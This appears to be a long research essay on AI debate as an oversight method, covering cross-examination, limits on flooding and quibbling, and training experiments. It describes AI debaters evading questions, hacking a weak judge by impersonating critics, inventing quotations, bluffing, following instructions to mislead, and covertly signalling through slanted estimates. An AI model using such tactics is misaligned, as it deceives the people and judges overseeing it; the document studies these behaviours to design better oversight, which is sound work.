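The dishonest debaters often escaped by keeping attention away from the weak parts of their arguments. They ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them or complained that they were too vague to answer. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. The debaters often just repeated the most persuasive parts of their cases in slightly different words.

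In one exchange about icebergs, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same after melting if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater replied "What do you mean by the density varying?" and asked whether the overall density stayed constant. They then asked why the honest debater gave the same answer for two icebergs of different densities. The honest debater now had two questions to answer, while their own remained unanswered. Barnes and colleagues explain that the dishonest debater was only pretending not to understand, in order to stall. A judge could hardly have known this from the transcript, because asking what a term means is normally a good move.

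Dishonest debaters also controlled how the judge approached the problem by breaking it down in a misleading way and then making claims that were each true. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they spent the debate attacking such an argument than when they could present their own case. The team therefore had both debaters write at the same time and gave each room to build an argument and attack the other's.

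Reading more carefully would not have helped the judges. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes gave the example of listening to two physicists discuss a problem you don't understand, when each says the other has made a mistake. The listener can only guess which accusation to pursue, but the physicists know which mistake is real. The new rules therefore let the debaters decide, through their objections, what the debate is about.

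### One contested point at a time

Under these rules, a round goes as follows:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. Each gives two to four short claims, with a limit of 250 characters for the whole argument.
2. Each debater lists objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters. An objection can target one claim or the step from the claims to the conclusion.
3. The debater under attack concedes or contests each objection. A conceded objection becomes part of that debater's argument.
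4. One contested objection becomes the topic of the next round, in which one side defends the original claim and the other defends the objection.
5. When no contested objection is left, or the debate reaches its limit on rounds, the judge decides who won the last round. The winner of that round wins the whole debate.

These rules apply the recursion of the prime-counting game to ordinary language, and they deal with several of the evasions. The rules require a decision on each objection, so a debater can no longer leave one unanswered. Repeating a persuasive opening doesn't help, because the judge reads earlier rounds only for context. Numbered references let a debater write "(3) implies (4)" instead of paraphrasing, and the judge can trust that each number stands for the exact words.

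The rules did not settle who chooses the objection for the next round. To make the test hard, Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes a later version in which a debater gives up a small part of its score to make the choice.

How the judge should interpret a concession is less clear. The team told judges to assume that a conceded objection was probably a good one, but doubted that this was right. A debater with a 10 percent chance of winning gains from raising any objection that gives it a better chance, even if the objection is weak. Its opponent should contest the objection only if that offers better odds than conceding it and continuing. Objections and concessions therefore partly reflect how each side rates its chances, and a judge who treats them only as evidence about physics will sometimes be wrong.

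### One phrase, two meanings

Short, fixed claims are easy to attack only if everyone knows what they mean. A debater can rarely define an unfamiliar concept precisely in 250 characters, and the team found that dishonest debaters exploited this. One argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. This argument needs two claims to be true, that the iceberg's displacement increases and that the water spills over if it does. Whether each is true depends on what "the iceberg" means.

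| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | Would an increase make the water spill over? |
|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | Yes | Not necessarily |
| The ice and the air inside it | No | Yes |

Neither meaning makes both claims true. The dishonest debater says they meant the ice alone if the honest debater contests the first claim, and the ice and the air if the honest debater contests the second. This is the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone advances a strong claim and, when challenged, defends a weaker one that the same words could express. It is named after castles with a pleasant courtyard (the bailey) and a fortified mound (the motte) to retreat to under attack.

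Recursion makes the trick easier because it separates the two claims. A judge who reads only the last round sees a reasonable defense of one claim and may never notice that the other claim needed a different meaning of the same term. The honest debater can explain this, but the explanation takes scarce space, and the judges often failed to follow it. Asking for a definition first also takes the judge's time. The judge can't simply rule against whoever speaks ambiguously, because honest debaters do too.

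Rewriting the question more carefully would not solve this, but the question can also be ambiguous. To address that, Barnes and Christiano added a "question-definer", a person who tells the debaters what the original wording means. This person knows about as much physics as the judge, doesn't see the debate and doesn't know the answer. In the bus lane debate, the question-definer could have ruled before the first argument that "shortened bus journeys" referred to the whole day, but the ruling would not have covered words that A introduced later.

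### Questioning a copy

Barnes first wanted debaters to write down, before the debate began, every claim they might need. She told Filan this was hopeless because an opponent can lead a debate in far too many directions to prepare for. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that doesn't know what happened later.

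Cross-examination follows this suggestion. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the protocol saves a copy of that debater as it was at that moment. The opponent can later question this copy, with each question and answer limited to 200 characters. The rules of Barnes and colleagues allow a moderate number of questions, for example ten, each put to a fresh copy that hasn't seen the other answers. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge has to read only the answers that a debater quotes.

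In the iceberg example, the honest debater asks the copy whether "displacement" refers to the ice alone or to the ice and the air. The copy doesn't know which claim its opponent will contest, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. If it answers "the ice alone", the honest debater contests the step from displacement to spilling. If it answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater contests the claim that displacement increases, because the air escapes instead of sinking with the ice. If it refuses to choose, the honest debater can rephrase the question and then show the judge the refusals.

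Debaters can use this trick even in arithmetic. In another example from Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater says that there are five primes up to 10 and that two of them lie "between 5 and 10". There are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). If the range includes 5, it contains two primes, but the debater has counted 5 twice to reach a total of five. If the range excludes 5, it contains only 7. A copy of the debater has to say which range it means, and either answer shows the honest debater which claim to challenge.

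The same method would have helped B in the bus-lane debate. B asked A whether its "yes" covered the whole day, and A replied with a remark about the many senses of "journey". B could have put the question to a copy of A saved just after the opening line. If the copy had said "off-peak hours only", B could have shown that A was answering a different question. If it had said "the whole day", B could have quoted the survey's all-day average, which rose from 21 minutes to 23.

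### What ten answers can show

Suppose each of the ten copies of the dishonest debater picks one of two meanings at random to avoid committing to either. The probability that the other nine all match the first is (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512, so the honest debater can almost certainly quote two contradictory answers. A debater that always gives the same meaning avoids the contradiction but shows its opponent which claim to attack.

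A debater could also choose one meaning most of the time. If it says "the ice alone" nine times out of ten, all ten answers agree about 35 percent of the time. When they do, the honest debater can take "the ice alone" as the meaning and challenge the step that is false under it. If the dishonest debater switches to the other meaning during the debate, the honest debater can quote the copies' answers against it.

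Repeated questions can also make an honest debater look dishonest. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, and a copy may misread a question. If an honest copy gives a stray answer 5 percent of the time, ten questions produce at least one stray answer about 40 percent of the time. The rules let the questioner choose which answer to show, so a dishonest debater could present the stray answer as proof of deceit. A protocol should therefore show the judge how many copies gave each answer. One reader of the writeup also worried about questions so obscure and irrelevant to the debate that two honest answers could easily differ. A judge needs to consider whether the difference matters to the contested claim.

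The wording of a question can also reveal to the copy which claim the honest debater is challenging, as in "Do you mean the ice alone, as you need for claim 3?" A neutral question about what the phrase means avoids this.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a stricter version. A debater can erase its opponent's memory of the debate so far and ask it to commit to whether a proposition is true or false. The answer then counts in the main debate. This leaves less room for evasion, but neither answer fits some propositions. Barnes and Christiano's example is "The King of France is bald", since France has no king. Asking whether someone has stopped cheating on their taxes is similarly unfair because it assumes they once cheated. Barnes and Christiano avoid the problem by having debaters argue about which of two answers to a question is better.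 A stricter protocol could allow "neither" as an answer and require the debater to say which assumption it rejects.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, cross-examination extends debate from the problems in PSPACE to those in a larger class, NEXP. The proof of a correct "yes" answer to a NEXP problem may be exponentially long, so no judge could read it, and a computer may need exponential time to check it.

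The extra reach comes from removing ambiguity. Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false result of an enormous calculation. It describes what the computer's memory contained halfway through, and the honest debater picks the half with the error. They repeat this on the chosen half until only one step remains. This procedure works when the memory's contents are short enough to write down. Otherwise, the dishonest debater can give only a summary that fits a vast number of possible contents, and it can choose among them after seeing which half its opponent attacks. It can choose contents that really follow from the starting point if the opponent attacks the first half, or contents that really lead to the false result if the opponent attacks the second.

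With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of the dishonest debater, taken from the start of the debate, for any single digit in the calculation. The copy doesn't know which half is in dispute. If its answers are consistent, they amount to one complete record of the calculation, even though nobody writes it out. Since the result is false, the record must contain a wrong step. The honest debater narrows the dispute to that step, which involves only a few digits, and the judge checks it. If the dishonest debater changes a digit to make the step come out right, the honest debater can quote the copy's original answer.

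The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the honest debater knows what the other's copies will say. Barnes and Christiano later said that the hope they had based on this result was overly optimistic. If the debaters are limited to polynomial-time computation, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA. Each of these has a proof short enough to write out in full, which a judge can check in a reasonable time using random choices. An honest debater with limited computing power may also be unable to find the error in an obfuscated argument, even if the copies answer every question. The caution about PSPACE in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* applies even more strongly to NEXP.

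### Keeping a record of commitments

Formal dialogue games hold players to what they have said by keeping a commitment store, a list of each player's current commitments. *A Formal Perspective On The Pragma-Dialectical Discussion Model* (2014) uses the philosopher Charles Hamblin's notion of commitment in a simple game based on critical discussion. Each player can read both lists but change only their own. Walton and Krabbe's rule that a speaker must defend or retract a challenged claim also requires a record of what the speaker has claimed.

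In this game, a player who gives a reason for a standpoint commits to both the reason and the claim that it justifies the standpoint. The opponent can challenge either, and retracting the argument removes both from the player's list of commitments. The iceberg argument has the same structure: it claims that displacement increases and that this makes the water spill over. In the game, however, each statement is a formula with a fixed meaning. If the list recorded the English phrase "the iceberg's displacement increases", the debater would be committed to those words but could still change what it meant by them.

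Cross-examination can supply the missing definition. If a copy of the debater says that "the iceberg" means the ice alone, the protocol can add that answer to the debater's commitments. The debater must then keep using the phrase with that meaning unless it openly changes the definition.

Pragma-dialectics gives each party the right to ask for clarification and obliges the other to provide it. In *Correspondence between the pragma-dialectical discussion model and the argument interchange format*, Visser, Bex and colleagues (2011) drew a flow chart of the moves in a critical discussion as a first step toward software. To keep it simple, they assumed that the parties understood each other and left out requests for clarification. That is reasonable for a first model, but a debate protocol needs those requests. It also has to handle debaters who use them to avoid a question, as the dishonest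 debater did in the iceberg exchange. One solution is to let debaters ask a copy of their opponent for clarification, outside the main debate, and still require them to answer the original question.

A formal game can detect some contradictions by itself. Visser and colleagues describe Mackenzie's game DC, in which a player may ask "Why P?" about a claim P. If the player who asks is already committed to statements that immediately imply P, the opponent can demand that the player resolve the conflict. For example, a debater who has accepted that all floating ice displaces its own weight in water, and that this iceberg is floating ice, can't keep demanding a reason to believe that the iceberg displaces its own weight. A program can enforce this rule if the debaters express their claims in a formal language.

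A program can do less with ordinary English, but it can still enforce much of the procedure. It can apply length limits, require a decision on every objection and check that quotations match the record. It can give a copy the transcript only up to the right moment. The 2014 game also forbids a player to repeat a move exactly, but a debater can get around that by changing a few words, because a program can't reliably tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Even the formal game relies on some outside method to decide whether a reason supports a conclusion.

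The formal games should be changed for debate so that the judge can see what each debater has withdrawn, even though the debater no longer has to defend it. In the games, a retracted argument disappears from the player's commitments, and Visser and colleagues note that the player can then put it forward again in a different form. This lets an honest player repair a bad argument, but a dishonest debater could use it to abandon one meaning and return with the other.

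### Cross-examining people

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the OpenAI team looked for substitutes. In the first, the debaters tell each other in advance what they mean by their terms. If one later gives a definition that surprises the other, they go back to the statement in question and replay the debate from there. This depends on good faith, since a debater who expects to lose could keep forcing replays.

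The second method uses teams of two, and each debater's partner leaves the room before the debate starts. When an opponent suspects that a definition has changed, the partner sees the debate only up to the original statement and says what it meant. The partner can also read the debater's private notes, so debaters have a reason to write their meanings down. In the first version, the challenger's partner saw both answers and tried to guess which one came from the person who had been out of the room. A correct guess won the debate. A reader pointed out that blind guessing succeeds half the time, so a team that expected to lose would gain by challenging even an honest answer. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version when they described it.

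Barnes's team offered a general argument and several practical examples that looked promising as evidence that cross-examination helps. In August 2020, Barnes used *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* to invite people who were "very good at argumentation and deception" to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. Judges would have five minutes to decide the last round. By December, the team had found that dishonest debaters could use obfuscated arguments, which cross-examination doesn't stop. Barnes told Filan that the team thought it had fixed the problem of ambiguity. The team had watched many debates, but its judgment doesn't show how many more correct verdicts cross-examination produces.

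*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists replicating the benefit of cross-examination with people as an open task. It notes that more recent human experiments, such as one by Michael and colleagues in 2023, did not use cross-examination. It also warns that human substitutes can't fully reproduce a snapshot of a debater's mind. A failed replication could therefore result from a poor substitute, even if cross-examination worked well for AI systems.

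### Language models and consistent falsehoods

Language models are easy to copy, because a protocol can give the same model the transcript up to the chosen statement. But success with a fixed model would not show that training works. Cross-examination rewards a debater for giving the same answers as its own copies while being unpredictable to its opponent. These aims conflict because the opponent is also a copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates must make the same choice but have no secret way to coordinate. They suspect that this game has no stable solution and that training could be erratic.

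Two recent experiments with language models give only indirect evidence. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that judges did better as their general ability increased, while the persuasive debaters trying to mislead them did about equally well at every level of ability. Its simple form of debate assumed that both debaters would engage faithfully, so the result shows little about how a judge would cope with a debater that evades questions. In February 2026 Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to endorse plausible-sounding arguments, and the debate transcripts made this worse. Cross-examination might not help in that situation, because both debaters could defend their wrong answers consistently.

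A single debater can do the same. If every copy of A says that the all-day average fell, B has no contradiction to show and needs either the survey or a flaw in A's reasoning that the judge can recognize. Cross-examination stops a debater from changing its story, but if the judge can't check the evidence, questioning may never expose a false claim that fits everything else the debater has said.

Even accurate answers leave a debater some freedom. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a mathematical model of debate with cross-examination. In each round, one debater states the probability that the next digit of a calculation is 1. The protocol chooses the digit by combining random numbers from copies of both debaters, so that neither side can rig it. The opponent can dispute the stated probability, but the judge rejects it only if it is off by more than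 a fixed margin.

Within that margin, the debater can make its estimates slightly too high or too low and still win with an honest case. By doing this throughout the debate, it can signal something about a question the judge was never asked to decide. Each estimate reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose letting the cross-examiner check several rounds together for errors that lean in the same direction. This leaves less room for a persistent slant but gives the judge more work.

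## Limiting delay, flooding and nitpicking

A debater with a consistent story can survive cross-examination and still use up the time for debate. In the bus-lane dispute, A could repeat the off-peak average in every turn, list a dozen minor findings from the survey, or argue about whether waiting at the stop counts as part of a "journey". Each tactic takes time away from comparing the all-day averages before and after the lane opened, which would settle the question. The tactics break different rules of critical discussion, and sometimes none, so they need different remedies.

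### Which rules they break

A debater that repeats a claim instead of answering a challenge breaks rule 2, the obligation to defend. If it repeats the claim after its defense has failed, it breaks rule 9, the concluding rule. But until someone decides that the defense has failed, a debater can restate its case in new words without breaking the rules. Paul Dunne's work on dispute protocols calls this kind of delay prevarication. *How To Lose An Argument* (1998) remarks that the endless filibuster soon bores spectators but ought to interest argumentation theorists. It should also interest debate designers, because an AI debater can keep arguing long after a human judge has stopped being able to pay attention.

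Flooding means making many weak claims at once, each of which takes little effort to state and a lot to refute. Claims with no bearing on the answer break rule 4, the relevance rule. But a debater can make fifteen claims that each bear slightly on the answer, none of which breaks a rule. The debater then has a duty to defend all fifteen, but can take it on safely because rule 2 applies only on request and the opponent has no room for fifteen requests.

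Quibbling means fussing over wording or over errors too small to affect the answer. A quibble that misreads the opponent breaks rule 10, the language rule, and one that attacks something the opponent never claimed breaks rule 3. A complaint about a real but harmless ambiguity breaks neither, and the quibbler can appear to be enforcing the rules, because rule 10 also requires both parties to speak clearly.

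A quibbler's obligations depend on its role. Van Laar and Krabbe note that when both parties defend a standpoint, both have a burden of proof. They were more interested in an opponent who only casts doubt, and they hold that this opponent's obligations depend on how the other side reacts to the criticism. A protocol could use this idea against quibbles by letting the debater under attack ask how the objection would change the answer. The critic would then have to explain this or drop the objection.

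A ban on all uncooperative behavior would go too far. In *More on non-cooperation in dialogue logic* (2001), the logicians Dov Gabbay and John Woods defend what they call stone-walling dialogues. They agree that people must cooperate enough to have a dialogue at all, but argue that refusing to cooperate further can serve legitimate goals. For example, an honest debater facing fifteen weak claims should be free to ignore most of them without the judge taking its silence for agreement.

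### The arithmetic of flooding

Suppose a weak claim takes 10 words to make and 40 words to refute. A debater can fit fifteen such claims into a 150-word turn, but a 150-word reply can refute only three of them, which leaves twelve unanswered. Longer turns don't fix this, because the opponent can refute at most a quarter of the claims as long as both sides have the same limit. With 600 words each, the debater makes sixty claims and the opponent refutes fifteen.

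A limit on the number of claims works better. If a turn can contain at most three claims, the opponent needs 120 words to refute them and has 150. The OpenAI team used a similar limit in its structured rounds with human debaters, allowing two to four claims per argument.

How a judge counts claims also affects whether flooding works. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts each weak claim one time in five, independently of the others. If one accepted claim is enough to win, a debater with fifteen weak claims wins about 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁵). If the debater instead loses when any claim is rejected, adding weak claims lowers its chance of winning. This stricter rule also hurts honest debaters. If the judge accepts each true claim 95 percent of the time, a sound argument with fifteen claims is accepted only 46 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for one with three claims.

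A single successful objection is usually enough to defeat an answer, so a critic gains by raising every objection it can think of unless the protocol gives it a reason to be selective.

### Paying for the next round

Payments are meant to stop delay in recursive debates. Barnes and Christiano describe a problem they call looping. If the protocol picks at random which debater chooses the next topic, a dishonest debater can choose the same question every time it is picked, and the debate can go on indefinitely without reaching anything simple enough for the judge to check.

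Their remedy is to ask both debaters, at the end of each round, whether they will give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, that debater chooses the next topic. If both will, the protocol picks one of them at random to choose it.

Barnes and Christiano don't specify the size of the penalty, so suppose that a win earns 1 point, a loss earns nothing and the debater loses 0.05 points for each choice. Twenty repetitions would then lose the debater a full point, as much as a win earns. A sensible debater would stop much sooner, because another round improves the expected score only if it raises the chance of winning by more than five percentage points.

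The penalty also applies to the honest debater. Narrowing a dispute about 128 numbers down to one by repeated halving takes seven choices, so at 0.05 points per choice the honest debater loses 0.35 points. The prime-counting game with a hundred-digit binary number takes about a hundred choices and would lose it five points, so no honest debater would play it to the end. Lowering the penalty to 0.005 points per choice allows a debate that deep by reducing the loss to half a point, but it also allows a dishonest debater to delay by repeating itself a hundred times for the same half point.

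Payments also fail if running out of time favors the staller. Suppose the debate can last at most ten rounds and both sides offer to pay every round. The honest debater needs to win the random draw at least seven times to finish its halving, which happens only 17 percent of the time. The staller spends at most half a point. If the judge tends to side with the staller when the question is still open, the staller may gain more from the delay than it spends. A protocol with a limit on rounds should therefore treat an unfinished debate as a reason to withhold a verdict, or count it against the side that paid for the repeated rounds.

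Refunding the winner's payments could spare the honest side, much as some courts make the loser cover the winner's legal costs. But the refund would help only when the judge picks the right winner, and a staller that expects to win by confusing the judge would also expect to get its payments back.

### Replies that must change something

A relevance rule bars moves that make no difference to the debate. Prakken's (2005) dialogue games provide a structure for such rules. Every move must attack or surrender to an earlier move by the other side, and the designer can choose how strictly to require relevance.

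A strict version of the rule would count a reply only if it changed which side was ahead on the main question. Suppose A claims that the bus lane works and B objects that the all-day average rose from 21 minutes to 23. A's claim counts as failed until A answers. A second objection from B would not count, because the claim has already failed. Nor would it count if A repeated that the lane works, because that doesn't attack B's objection. The rule therefore makes a flooder present its claims one at a time and gives the opponent a chance to answer each before the next.

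The program that enforces the rule still can't check whether a move labeled as an attack is one, so A could restate its opening claim in new words and label it an attack. The program would also accept a quibble such as "The survey never defines a journey", which is formally an attack on B's figure, whatever its merits.

Refusing moves is also risky when new evidence can arrive. Prakken showed in *Relating Protocols for Dynamic Dispute with Logics for Defeasible Argumentation* that some types of protocol that work well with a fixed body of information stop being sound or fair when the information can change. Roughly, a protocol is sound if a side can win only when the logic supports it, and fair if a side that the logic supports is able to win. Prakken also found a protocol that has both properties when information changes. Information often changes in AI debates, because a debater may quote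 a new passage from the survey at any point. An objection refused in round two may be decisive in round five, so debaters need a way to bring refused moves back.

Debaters may also disagree about whether a move was relevant. *Metadialogues* (2002) describes such a disagreement as a second dialogue about the first, whose main purpose is to help the first reach its goal. A debater that wants delay would rather argue about relevance than continue the original debate, so the judge should rule on relevance immediately and allow no argument about the ruling.

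### A critic trained against a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested word limits on debaters that Google DeepMind trained to win. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward for training another model. The trained model tends to find and exploit systematic errors in the judge, which researchers call reward hacking. In a debate, this becomes judge hacking, where a debater wins through the judge's predictable errors.

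One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both debaters. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated while the debaters trained. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge working alone solved 66.7 percent of the problems held back from training. The debaters' model started slightly below the judge's level and soon passed it, so for most of the training the judge was weaker than the debaters it supervised.

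A debate consisted of a solution and a critique. The proposer solved the problem, the critic read the solution and argued against it, and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. The judge voted eight times on each debate. The proposer's reward r was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic received 1 − r, so a six-to-two vote for the proposer gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both debaters could reason privately before writing anything for the judge.

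Kenton and colleagues compared debate with a baseline in which the judge saw only the proposer's solution. They used the true answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that rewarded the proposer for matching them. That run shows roughly how much the model could have learned from a perfect judge.

They measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares its verdicts with the truth:

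MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge accepted. TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers it rejected. The result is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

The coefficient is more informative than the percentage of correct verdicts, as an invented example shows. Out of 100 solutions, 75 are right. A judge that accepts 70 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones is correct 85 percent of the time and has a coefficient of 0.58. After the proposer learns to fool it, the judge accepts 74 of the right ones and 23 of the wrong ones. It is still correct 76 percent of the time, but its coefficient drops to 0.17 because it now accepts almost everything.

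In the baseline, the coefficient fell steadily, and the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined. With debate, the coefficient held up much longer, and accuracy leveled off and did not decline. Peak accuracy on the held-out problems was 74.7 percent with debate, 72.6 percent without it and 77.3 percent with true answers as the reward. Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers.

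Two percentage points is a modest gain. Kenton and colleagues rightly regard the lasting accuracy as more important. On a task without known answers, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop, so a method that stays at its best accuracy is more useful than one that reaches it briefly.

The comparison has weak points. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87 percent probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also trained the debaters at a quarter of the baseline's learning rate to keep the two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. Slower learning alone might delay judge hacking. A baseline trained at the same rate would show how much of the benefit came from the critic.

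The baseline's hacks show fairly clearly that the judge needed help. In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile over the course of a day, and the secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would come first after lunch and answered 128, which the judge accepted. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary might already have typed letter 9, or the boss might bring it later in the afternoon. The proposer also wrote in its solution that "Bob can't find flaws", although this version had no critic, and predicted an "easy win".

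Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of the baseline's solutions impersonated the judge or the critic in this way. The judge's written evaluations meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Such tricks spread easily because they exploit a weakness the judge has on every problem, while solving each problem may take different mathematics.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

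Debate did not work in preliminary runs without a word limit. The critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, whether the solution was right or wrong. The judge favored long critiques, as human judges also do to some extent. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton with the same title as the study, reports that accuracy then collapsed. This is to be expected, since a proposer that loses whatever it writes has no incentive to give right answers.

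Brown-Cohen and Kenton also note that the order of turns favors the critic. The critic sees the solution before it writes, so it can adapt its attack, while the proposer has to prepare for every attack in advance. The critic needs only one objection to succeed, so every extra paragraph gives it another chance.

Kenton and colleagues then limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced its reward in proportion to any excess. Training went similarly under all three limits and reached similar peak accuracy. The critic no longer took over the game, although at 150 words it became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The proposer's accuracy stayed stable even then. They conclude that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless something restricts the players.

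A hundred words can be enough for a serious objection. In one debate, the proposer had to minimize an expression and assumed that a sum could reach the lowest value the proposer's calculation seemed to allow. The critic pointed out that no three positive numbers could produce that value. The judge checked the point at length and correctly rejected the answer.

Other errors take more explaining, and a critic that runs out of words can't show them to the judge. Kenton and colleagues name this as the main drawback of the limit but did not measure how many good objections it suppressed. The similar results at 50 and 150 words suggest that few were lost in contest mathematics. Explaining an error spread across several files of a program could easily take more words.

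A length limit that helps against a critic's padding can do harm when applied to the proposer's solution. In a version without a critic, Kenton and colleagues asked the proposer to write numbered steps of limited length so that the judge could check each one. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster, perhaps because the format distracted the model from the mathematics.

### Nitpicking and invented quotations

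The limit shortened the critiques but didn't make them fair. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. It had learned to point out steps the proposer really had skipped, which the judge found convincing, and to complain about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex.

One problem asked for the values of x for which three logarithms form a geometric sequence. The proposer found both values, 64 and 1/4, and separately checked the case in which the first term is zero. The critic called this check contradictory and declared it the "single, outcome-changing error". The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

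The critic had taken that phrase from its instructions. The default prompt described it as an "Honest Broker" that should confirm correct solutions and otherwise name the one error that changed the answer. Another prompt told it to present the strongest case against the solution. After training, critics with either prompt behaved in the same adversarial way, because the reward was the same. The Honest Broker prompt is close to a relevance rule, and its failure shows that such a rule achieves little when nothing enforces it.

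Complaints about ambiguity seldom won a majority of the eight votes, but the critic may have kept making them because its reward was the average of the votes. A critic that quibbles with a correct solution and wins two votes gets 0.25, while a critic that honestly confirms the solution gets close to zero. A reward based on the majority would give zero in both cases and so remove the incentive to quibble, but it would also remove the smoother signal that Kenton and colleagues averaged the votes to get.

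Kenton and colleagues also tested a weaker judge, which had no private reasoning and had to keep its visible answer under fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems by itself. With this judge, the critic went further and bluffed most of the time, and the judge was easily swayed. The critic invented quotations from the solution, falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and used bold type and capitals. Most of its valid objections concerned copying mistakes.

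Invented quotations should be the easiest of these tactics to stop, because a program can check quotations against the solution before the judge reads the critique. The program can't catch false accusations of misreading in the same way, because someone has to compare the solution with the problem.

### An extra round for a weaker judge

For the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues added a round in which the proposer answered the critique under a similar word limit. The judge's coefficient held up best with this rebuttal, less well with a critique alone and worst with no critic. Accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge supported almost the same accuracy as the standard judge did with a critique alone.

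In one debate, the critic told the judge to look carefully at a derivative in the solution without saying that anything was wrong. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and explained its purpose, and the judge accepted the correct answer. Such a hint takes the critic little effort and, if the proposer doesn't reply, may leave a weak judge with a doubt that it can't resolve.

The rebuttals also fell short of reasonable discussion, as the proposer learned to use bold type, capitals and accusations against the critic. Yet the judge focused more on the mathematics than when it read only the critique. In preliminary tests, an extra round did not help the standard judge, so it seems worth adding mainly when the judge can't check a critique on its own.

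### Instructions to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also told the proposer to give a wrong answer that looked convincing, to test whether the reward could overcome the instruction. At first the proposer followed the instruction, sometimes clumsily. It once wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". When asked for the smallest number that met a list of conditions, it showed that every case it had tried was impossible and then answered 1024 anyway.

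During training, the proposer stopped following the instruction and went back to solving the problems correctly. Its peak accuracy came close to that of a proposer with the normal prompt. This happened with and without a critic, so the critic was not the only cause. Debate still gave a higher peak and a more reliable judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving a problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

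The researchers also told some critics to push the weakened judge toward the wrong verdict. These critics invented arithmetic errors and continued to do so after training. The judge performed worse, but the proposer's accuracy rose about as much as with a normal critic. The difference makes sense because training always rewards the critic for a rejection, and an invented error can cause one.

The test was mild, as Kenton and colleagues say. Training can easily override a prompt, but a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be much harder to change.

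A separate experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that the critic could assess solutions better than its critiques conveyed. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when trained to do so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the frozen judge to the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too erratic to learn from, or critiques may have rarely changed them. In either case, a rule that makes critics more honest won't help much if the judge doesn't respond to honest criticism.

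### Choosing among limits, payments and relevance rules

How much a critic's misconduct matters depends on what the debate is for. Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to discard the critic after training and keep only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts, and accept that it may lie as long as the proposer learns to give correct answers. They still worry about its bluster, because limits on it may also block substantive criticism and let subtle flaws get past the judge. In a one-off check, the critique directly affects a verdict that someone will act on, so an invented quotation that would do little harm over thousands of training debates can cause a correct answer to be rejected.

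Limits on words and claims are the best place to start for either purpose. A program can enforce them without understanding the argument, and evidence from actual training supports word limits. These limits are blunt, but the penalty that Kenton and colleagues used offers a way around this. It grew with the number of excess words, so a critic with a complicated but decisive objection could exceed the limit and accept the penalty. The designer would have to set the penalty high enough that padding never brings a net gain, which means testing it against the particular judge.

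Payments for recursion are worth adding when a debate may run to many rounds. They would do nothing in a debate with one solution and one critique, because neither debater can loop. The designer has to estimate how many rounds an honest debater needs and set the price so that the total payment for those rounds is much smaller than the reward for winning.

A quibble can be short and needs no extra round, so limiting quibbling requires a relevance rule. A simple rule would require the critic to identify the claim it attacks and say how the final answer would change. In the logarithm problem, the critic would have had to name a missing solution or reject one of the two that the proposer found, and the judge could have checked either claim by substitution. The rule needs an exception, because a critic may see that a proof fails without knowing the right answer, and silencing it would leave the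 error unchallenged. The protocol should let such a critic say that the answer is unsupported, and the judge should treat that as a weaker charge than a demonstrated mistake.

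## Handling arguments that break no rule: hidden errors and misleading selection

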